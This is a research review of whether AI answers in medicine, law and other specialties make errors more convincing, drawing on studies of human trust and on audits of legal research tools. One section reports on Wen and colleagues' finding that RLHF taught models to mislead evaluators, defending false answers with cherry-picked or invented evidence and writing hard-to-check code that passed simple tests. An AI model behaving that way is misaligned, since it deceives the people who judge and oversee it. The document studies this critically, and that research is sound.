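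The experiment is an incomplete test of whether errors become more convincing. The crowd workers chose the better answer overall and did not mark statements as true or false, so the 70% figure does not measure how many errors they accepted. Some of the imitation model's answers were presumably correct and deserved their ratings. Gudibande and colleagues also compared the imitation models with ChatGPT, not with the base models they were built on. They report that the base models often failed to follow instructions at all, which suggests that readers would have rejected many of those answers at a glance. If so, training removed an obvious sign of unreliability, but the study has no figures for how readers would have judged the base models' errors.

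Narrower training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia, and its accuracy on real questions of that kind rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. This is closer to specialist training than the main experiment is, because a specialist model is meant to answer the kind of question it was trained on. The danger is in questions just outside that range, as Porwal and colleagues found with their software library.

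### Training on human approval

The most direct measurement of errors becoming more convincing comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is different from specialist training. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that the second program rates highly. People rate a false answer they believe as highly as a true one, so the model can improve its score by becoming more accurate or more persuasive.

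Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 judges were fluent readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, too little time to read it all. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

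For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to learn from, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program. They chose this reward because they had found in a pilot study that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

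RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people believed their wrong answers much more often. On the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after training on ratings of arguments. With training on general preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The comparison is fairer still on the reading task, where each question had only one wrong option, so both versions of the model must have chosen the same false answer. Readers therefore saw the same error with two different arguments for it. The rise in acceptance can't come from a change in which mistakes the model made, as it could in the earlier example of a specialist that makes fewer crude errors.

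### Worse judgement or more trust

The results can also help to separate a loss of sensitivity from a shift in bias. Wen and colleagues report how often people accepted an answer (approval) and how often their judgement was wrong in either direction (evaluation error). With the model's own accuracy (correctness), these determine both kinds of mistake, as shares of all answers:

wrong answers accepted = (approval + evaluation error − correctness) ÷ 2

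right answers rejected = (evaluation error − approval + correctness) ÷ 2

If we assume that correctness didn't change at all, the published changes imply the following, in percentage points:

| Training | Approval | Evaluation error | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
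| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | about 0 |

People had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more inclined to accept answers, they would also have rejected fewer right ones, but the last column shows that this number barely fell. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, people even rejected more right answers than before, and 58.5% of their judgements were wrong, which is worse than chance. A general warning to be more careful would therefore not have solved the problem.

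Participants explained some of the reasons in their feedback. On the reading task, the trained models defended false answers with evidence they selected from the passage or invented. They also used arguments that were consistent but untrue, or that contained subtle errors about cause and effect. On the programming task, the trained model made fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and its programs were harder to read. Some partly wrong programs still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

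### Why this is not the same as specialist training

Training on specialist text, such as medical articles, rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for persuading a reader. If the model's errors become more believable, that is a side effect of writing like its sources. RLHF, by contrast, directly rewards any change that makes raters more likely to approve. We therefore can't assume that the effect Wen and colleagues found would be the same size in medical or legal models.

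Developers often combine the two kinds of training in one product. A specialist model's base may already have been through RLHF, and the developer may use experts' ratings to train the model further or, as with Med-PaLM, to choose between versions. Experts should notice more errors than crowd workers do, so their ratings would penalise more. Their ratings would still not penalise the errors they overlook, which laypeople would presumably find hardest to catch.

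On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted was 1.5 to 1.6 times as high after RLHF as before. If specialist training had an effect of that size, the specialist model would have to make at least a third fewer errors than its base model for readers to accept no more wrong answers overall. In their best results on multiple-choice exams, AstroSage and MedGemma reduced errors by slightly less than that. Nobody has measured how convincing those models' written errors are, so the comparison shows only that an effect this large would matter.

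The experiment also provides only limited evidence about RLHF. The models had only seven billion weights, and people had three minutes to check a long passage, which is hard. With more time, they would probably have caught more of the errors from both versions.

### Comparing the same errors

None of these experiments tested which errors laypeople believed when shown some from a base model and some from its specialist version. The Med-PaLM study used such a pair of models but did not test which errors laypeople believed. Wen and colleagues counted the errors that people accepted, but they did not train their model to specialise in a professional field.

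Ranade and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce fake reports about cyber threats. The review *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that feeding the fakes into a cyber-defence system led it to incorrect conclusions. This result shows a serious risk, but it is weak evidence about the mistakes a specialist model makes by accident, because someone who sets out to deceive can choose what to falsify.

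A proper test would also need many more errors than the Med-PaLM study produced. Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM each gave around 25 answers with inappropriate or incorrect content. If one layperson had judged whether to believe each of these answers, the study could have reliably detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points between the models, a much larger difference than even RLHF caused. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors that people accept would take nearly 400 judgements per model.

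## What laypeople and professionals catch

Several experiments have measured how many errors people miss in medical and other specialist answers. The answers either came from general models or contained errors created for the test. None of the experiments compared a specialist model with its base model, so they do not show whether fine-tuning makes errors harder to catch.

### Looking for errors on request

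*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people with and without medical training could find errors in answers to health questions. The 2,077 questions came from three existing collections. HealthQA has short questions written by medical experts, and MedicationQA has short questions from the public about drugs. LiveQA has longer questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, such as one from an airport worker with shingles who asked when it was safe to go back to work.

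About 74% of the answers contained an intentional error. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 the question and the correct answer and told it to write a plausible but wrong one. Some of these contradicted established facts, some contradicted themselves and some didn't properly address the question. One attributed pneumonia to cold air and dairy products.

The researchers recruited 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one, all through the same website. Three people from each group judged each of 500 answers, with a little over two minutes per answer. Macro-F1 was 0.70 for the medical evaluators and 0.57 for the laypeople.

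Macro-F1 combines missed errors with false alarms, but the published results allow a rough estimate of each. If A is accuracy, R is the average recall for correct and incorrect answers, and p is the share of answers with errors, then

share of errors caught: H = [A − 2(1 − p)R] ÷ (2p − 1)

share of correct answers flagged: F = 1 + H − 2R

In this table, each cell gives the medical evaluators' figure first and the laypeople's second:

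| Collection | Macro-F1 | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 0.79, 0.65 | 78%, 59% | 10%, 9% |
| MedicationQA | 0.71, 0.57 | 73%, 55% | 27%, 33% |
| LiveQA | 0.57, 0.47 | 60%, 47% | 44%, 39% |

The estimates suggest that laypeople missed between two fifths and half of the errors, while medical evaluators missed between a fifth and two fifths. These estimates assume that the 500 answers had the same mix of errors as the full set, and they don't fit every published figure exactly. On HealthQA, both groups flagged about one correct answer in ten, so laypeople missed more errors because they were worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just because they were reluctant to object. Their sensitivity (d′) comes to about 1.6, compared with 2 for the medical evaluators.

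On LiveQA, both groups did little better than guessing, with a sensitivity of about 0.4 for the medical evaluators and 0.2 for the laypeople. The macro-F1 gap between the groups was smaller there, mainly because medical training helped less. LiveQA probably supplied only about 60 of the 500 answers, so its figures are the least certain, but its long, personal questions may be the closest to what patients ask a chatbot.

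The medical evaluators said they combined their own knowledge with reference sources, including UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, which are written for clinicians, and the WebMD and UK National Health Service websites, which anyone can read. Some of the evaluators' advantage may therefore have come from knowing where to look.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.83 between the medical evaluators and the intended labels, but the evaluators' accuracy was at most 81%. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the two figures can't describe the same judgements. The paper's ethics statement also mentions six medical experts instead of 30. The direction of the gap is believable because it appears in all three collections, but its exact size is uncertain.

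Ordinary readers would probably catch fewer errors of this kind, because the participants knew they were looking for errors and most of the answers had one. Someone who called every answer wrong would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the laypeople were on any of the three collections.

### Believing answers from doctors and AI

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers from doctors.

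In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In an earlier study, *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, 392 participants correctly identified 65.5% of chatbot answers.

In the second experiment, people rated answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
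|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors', but not significantly. People's willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three types of answer.

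The researchers classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or worse, so three votes for "maybe" and one for "yes" were enough. Some of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong, so the 87% does not mean that people accepted 87% of false answers. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made their ratings harsher. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing who had written them, scored the AI and the doctors about equally.

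The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, was full of typing errors. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and may have trusted the AI more because it wrote more clearly. This would fit the Med-PaLM results, in which laypeople rated answers as more helpful even though incorrect content did not measurably fall.

People did much better in Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. The researchers showed 115 members of an online panel 15 short conversations with a medical chatbot, five of which contained wrong advice. These are the shares of people who thought the wrong advice was accurate:

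| Health problem | Chatbot's tone | Thought the wrong advice was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% |
| Rash | Confident | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% |

On average, people accepted 23% of the wrong advice and were neutral about another 19%. They rejected 14% of the correct advice. Age and self-rated health literacy had no significant relationship with trust.

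The errors themselves probably explain much of the difference from Shekar and colleagues' results. In the heartburn conversation, the chatbot told the user to ignore the problem because "heartburn is never dangerous", and few people need medical training to doubt such a sweeping claim. For the headache, the chatbot suggested eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which is how many people would explain a headache themselves. The response options also differed, since Denecke and Gabarron's participants could say they were neutral, while Shekar and colleagues' participants had to call each answer valid or invalid.

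An AI tool wrote the conversations in Denecke and Gabarron's study, and the researchers decided which advice was wrong without consulting a clinician. All participants saw the conversations in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious as they went on.

### Longer explanations and admitted doubt

Readers can't see the probability a model gave its answer, so they have to judge its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. Its 301 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and were answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

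The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' confidence had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of that information.

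Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because they had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for the models. The researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were typically 115 words and short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

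The effect of length on trust matters for specialist models that write longer answers than their predecessors, as Med-PaLM 2 did. If the effect carries over to these models, readers would trust the longer answers more even if they were no more accurate. They would accept more answers, both right and wrong, but would be no worse at telling them apart.

People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which it already did. In those ratings, readers' confidence was more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

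However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Patients don't always need to know the right answer, though, because recognising that an answer is doubtful may be enough to make them call a pharmacist.

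Getting a model to express the right amount of doubt is difficult. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put statistical predictions into words. The models used similar phrases for similar predictions, but the phrases didn't match the probabilities well, especially when they had to describe uncertainty.

Tentative wording can also fail to warn readers. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, people rated the chatbot as fairly confident whether it was meant to sound confident or tentative. They rated all ten pieces of correct advice as more confident than any of the five wrong ones, though they may have heard more confidence in advice they already believed. Of the wrong advice, the two tentative pieces were the most widely believed, but they concerned different health problems from the confident ones, so tone may not be the reason. "I am not sure that the answer is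 A" is also a much plainer warning than "it's probably just eye strain".

Disclaimers had no consistent effect in that study. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% without one. The disclaimers varied in wording and accompanied different advice, so the study can't show how well a good disclaimer would work.

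In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), 99 people rated a model's responses with different styles of explanation. Style made no significant difference to how competent, useful or trustworthy they found the responses, but most people gave high ratings throughout, which left little room for any style to do better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when they support a claim weakly.

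### Technical vocabulary and specialist labels

If professional vocabulary makes errors more convincing, readers should believe a false claim more often when it is written in technical terms than in plain words. None of the experiments described here directly compared the two. The closest evidence comes from *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), in which people used ordinary ChatGPT and SoftAIBot, an assistant designed to help with particular software. Fourteen of 16 participants assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its answers were well formatted. One said that its specific, step-by-step directions made it easy to trust.

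People trusted ordinary ChatGPT's errors too. One participant kept trusting it after it referred to a nonexistent "Zigzag" menu option. The researchers attribute much of this trust to coherent answers in plain English. People in Shekar and colleagues' study also rated answers higher when they found them easier to understand. Some participants in *Why Would You Suggest That?* said informal language made a response more trustworthy. Laypeople may therefore find plain, specific writing more convincing than jargon. If so, a specialist model that wrote like a journal article might persuade them less than a general chatbot, though it might still persuade professionals.

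The evidence about labels is better. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 American adults that health advice came from a human nurse, from ChatGPT or from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The results include only participants who correctly identified the source.

People rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant, and the sample was large enough that any advantage for the AI nurse is probably less than 0.1 points. People were also about equally willing to recommend following either AI's advice. Describing the tool as a specialist therefore didn't help it much, if at all.

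People who were more sceptical of doctors and more confident about managing their own health tended to find the AI nurse more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18). There was no such relationship for ChatGPT.

All the advice about diet and chest pain was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether the label makes people accept wrong answers. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* has the same limitation because it used only high-quality texts about nutrition, partly to avoid spreading misinformation.

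Shekar and colleagues' third experiment did include less accurate answers. They told people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI, regardless of the real source. The "doctor" label made people trust high-accuracy AI answers more, but had no detectable effect on their trust in low-accuracy ones. Each combination of label and answer type received only about 110 ratings, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

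The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its supposed source. Landrum and colleagues gave some people advice that matched common expectations, such as eating less saturated fat to lower cholesterol, and gave others accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. People rated the surprising advice 0.20 points lower for credibility in the diet scenario and 0.48 points lower in the chest pain scenario.

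A reader who judges advice by whether it sounds right will reject some true statements and accept false ones that match a common belief. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern with questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot test. Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attribute this gap to their choice of difficult questions and don't expect it to hold generally. But a layperson's first guess is also wrong on many questions that come up in professional work.

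### Professionals who receive wrong suggestions

Professionals can still follow a wrong suggestion, despite knowing more. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether that patient had recovered.

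The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. Afterwards, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100:

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
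| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices helped make the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so that group's expected recovery rate was about 65%, compared with 48% for the other group. Someone who compared only the overall recovery rates would have concluded the AI was correct. The physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to discover the mistake.

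This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of both groups recovered. On average, the physicians treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, so they had a reasonable chance to notice that the drug made no difference. They still thought it worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and doctors normally have good reason to trust an established classification. The experiments also did not include a group given labels from another source. Internet volunteers had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task that did not attribute the labels to an AI, so people may follow any official-looking label. The system only sorted patients into two groups, so the experiments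 did not test the effect of persuasive writing.

In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more, and neither did those with a more positive attitude to AI in general. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists who enjoy effortful thinking did not trust or rely on AI advice significantly more or less than others.

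Physicians facing an invented disease can't use most of what they know. Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms, which they read for a living. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

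| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to read the mammogram correctly. They still misread more than half of those mammograms. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion, and they would probably have misread some of the difficult mammograms anyway, so the drop in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong overstates how many errors the suggestions caused.

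### Lack of knowledge and over-reliance

A reader can miss an error because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because they trust the tool too much to use what they know. The *MEDHALU* results are mostly evidence of a lack of knowledge. Participants were told to look for errors, which should have limited over-reliance, and laypeople still caught fewer than the medical evaluators did. The mammogram results are better evidence of over-reliance, because the radiologists had the necessary training and the images in front of them.

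Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that novices relied too much on a system because they couldn't detect its errors. Experts who saw errors early trusted the system less from then on, while those who saw correct results first adjusted their trust as they went along. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study also saw correct suggestions first, but many didn't adjust their trust when wrong ones followed. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) concludes that expertise alone can't predict how much people trust a system, because their expectations and past experiences also matter.

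Thinking that you know a subject doesn't seem to help much in catching a model's errors. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly with those who expected to do worse. When judging whether GPT-3.5's answers were right, the first group had an AUC of 0.600 and the second 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups' confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average.

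People may also find a tool persuasive even when they notice that it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants received consistently helpful advice from a language model and others received a mix of good and bad advice. The second group rated the model much lower for reliability (4.0 versus 5.4) but only somewhat lower for persuasiveness (5.3 versus 6.0). Human advisers who gave mixed advice scored about the same as the model for reliability (3.8) but lower for persuasiveness (4.4).

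A warning can help people who already have the information to overrule the tool. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a warning on 175 students who had to classify tissue samples by the colour of their cells, and found that it made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The students could see the colours for themselves. Even with a warning, a layperson who has read that cold air and dairy products cause pneumonia would still need a reliable source to find out that this is wrong.

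## Audits of legal and medical tools that cite authoritative sources

Many products for lawyers and doctors connect a language model to a library of court judgments, statutes or medical literature, and their answers cite the sources a reader would need to catch an error. Auditors have found answers that cite real documents which don't support them, and people in one experiment rarely checked citations. However, most of these products rely on retrieval, so the audits are better evidence about retrieval than about specialist training.

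### How a retrieval tool answers

A retrieval tool typically searches its library for relevant passages, selects the best ones, drafts an answer from them and adds citations. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual preparation. The developer divides the source texts into short passages, and a program converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is

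similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

where q is the embedding of the question, p is the embedding of a passage, and 1 means that they point in the same direction. Nothing in this score reflects whether a judgment is still good law.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns the Westlaw database), the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States. The study found failures at every step.

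A search can fail by returning a passage that resembles the question only on the surface. The researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real opinion written by someone else. The researchers think the search matched the judge's name to a plaintiff called William Luther, in a document that used the word "judge" nine times.

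A tool can also find the right subject but select the wrong law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, it cited a real case that no court had overturned. But its answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. LexisNexis's symbol showing whether a case is still good law was positive because it referred to the cited case, not *Casey*.

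The model can misread a relevant passage when drafting its answer. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full rights over digital content they made in the game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Citation problems can hide errors made in earlier steps. Westlaw's tool often repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after drafting and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be false are the ones without a source.

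A tool can be unreliable even if each of its steps is fairly reliable. If each of the four steps independently worked 95% of the time, all four would work for only 81% of questions.

### Invented and misgrounded citations

A model that writes references from memory, as the scientific models in SciFactCheck did, often invents them, but a quick search exposes the invented references. A misgrounded citation is harder to catch because it refers to a real source that doesn't support the claim. To notice the error, the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it.

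*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that the source should suit the reader's situation. A study of young men might support a claim about a drug and still be a poor guide for an elderly woman.

In April 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* submitted a ten-page brief that cited an invented case and attributed an invented quotation to a real one. They wanted internal documents that State Farm, an insurer, was withholding as confidential legal communications. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed to handle the dispute. His sanctions order for the Central District of California (2025) describes how he found the errors.

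Wilner went to Westlaw to read several of the decisions the brief cited. One was *Booth v. Allstate*, which seemed to strongly support the plaintiff. He entered the citation and found nothing. He then searched the California and Ninth Circuit databases for any case with both names in its title and again found nothing, so the case apparently did not exist.

*National Steel Products*, by contrast, was a real decision. The brief quoted it as holding that an insurer's internal memos are not privileged unless they were written by or for a lawyer. Wilner discovered that the quotation was false only by looking for the words in the decision and not finding them.

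Wilner emailed the lawyers that afternoon, and two hours later they sent a revised brief without the two errors but with about half a dozen others still in it. He learned of these only after ordering the lawyers to explain what had happened and to check every citation themselves. About nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. Wilner disregarded the briefs and ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100.

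Wilner, an experienced judge, wrote that the false authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order. Some of the errors were easy to detect with a database, but nobody at either law firm seems to have checked the citations before filing the brief.

According to the ABA Journal, the lawyer who prepared the outline for the brief said he had used two legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and a general one, Google Gemini. Neither account shows which of them produced the errors, so the case is not evidence that specialist tools are worse.

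### Testing Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, for example because courts disagreed or the law had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

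The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. They marked the answers by hand, using their legal expertise. Another marker, who hadn't seen the original marks, assessed 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

They classified each answer by whether it was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it:

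| Answer | Citations for the key claims | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Support the claims | Accurate |
| Correct | Do not support the claims | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Missing | Incomplete |
| Contains a false statement | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| Declines or is irrelevant | Not assessed | Incomplete |

For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, it counts as hallucinated even though its conclusion is right. The hallucination rate is therefore not the same as the share of answers with false conclusions.

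A June 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* gives the detailed results. Small differences between its figures come from rounding and from a second round of marking:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI.

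Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error and take longer to check. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of error per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination instead of 21%. Length could explain a good part of the gap between the two tools, but probably not all of it.

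### A real case that held the opposite

One of Westlaw's errors concerned loans obtained by fraud. Suppose a bank lends money to a fraudster and later takes the house that secured the loan. A lawyer may need to know whether the house counts under the law as "any part" of the victim's property that has been returned. Westlaw's tool incorrectly answered that it does, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*.

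A lawyer who looked up *Robers* would find a real decision by the right court on the right subject, containing the phrase "any part". She would have to read the passage to learn that the Court had decided the opposite, holding that the phrase refers to the property the bank lost, which was the money, and not to the collateral.

Judgments are especially easy to misread in this way because they describe arguments and earlier rulings before rejecting them. In *Doo v. Packwood*, an appeal court reversed a trial court's refusal to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building. Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's view as the outcome of the case. Because the judgment describes that view, a program that only looked for matching words might well have approved the citation.

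Some errors would be obvious to a lawyer but not to a client. In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer could reject that statement without opening a source, but would have to open one to catch the *Robers* error unless they already knew the case.

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all list the documents they retrieved, which allowed Magesh and colleagues to suggest causes for the errors. These are the shares of each product's hallucinated answers in which a cause played a part, and one answer could have several:

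| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them. These errors may be the hardest to catch, because a reader has little reason to doubt a claim that cites a relevant case. Better search could therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect on average, as could training that removes crude errors.

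Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are subtler. That is plausible, but they didn't test how many of the errors practising lawyers would notice.

The tools also had clear successes. Lexis+ AI, for instance, recognised that one question relied on an outdated understanding of a time limit, explained the change and cited the current statute. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which could particularly help people without a lawyer, who are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law.

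### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the study for challenging a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about AI-Assisted Research, which the study hadn't tested.

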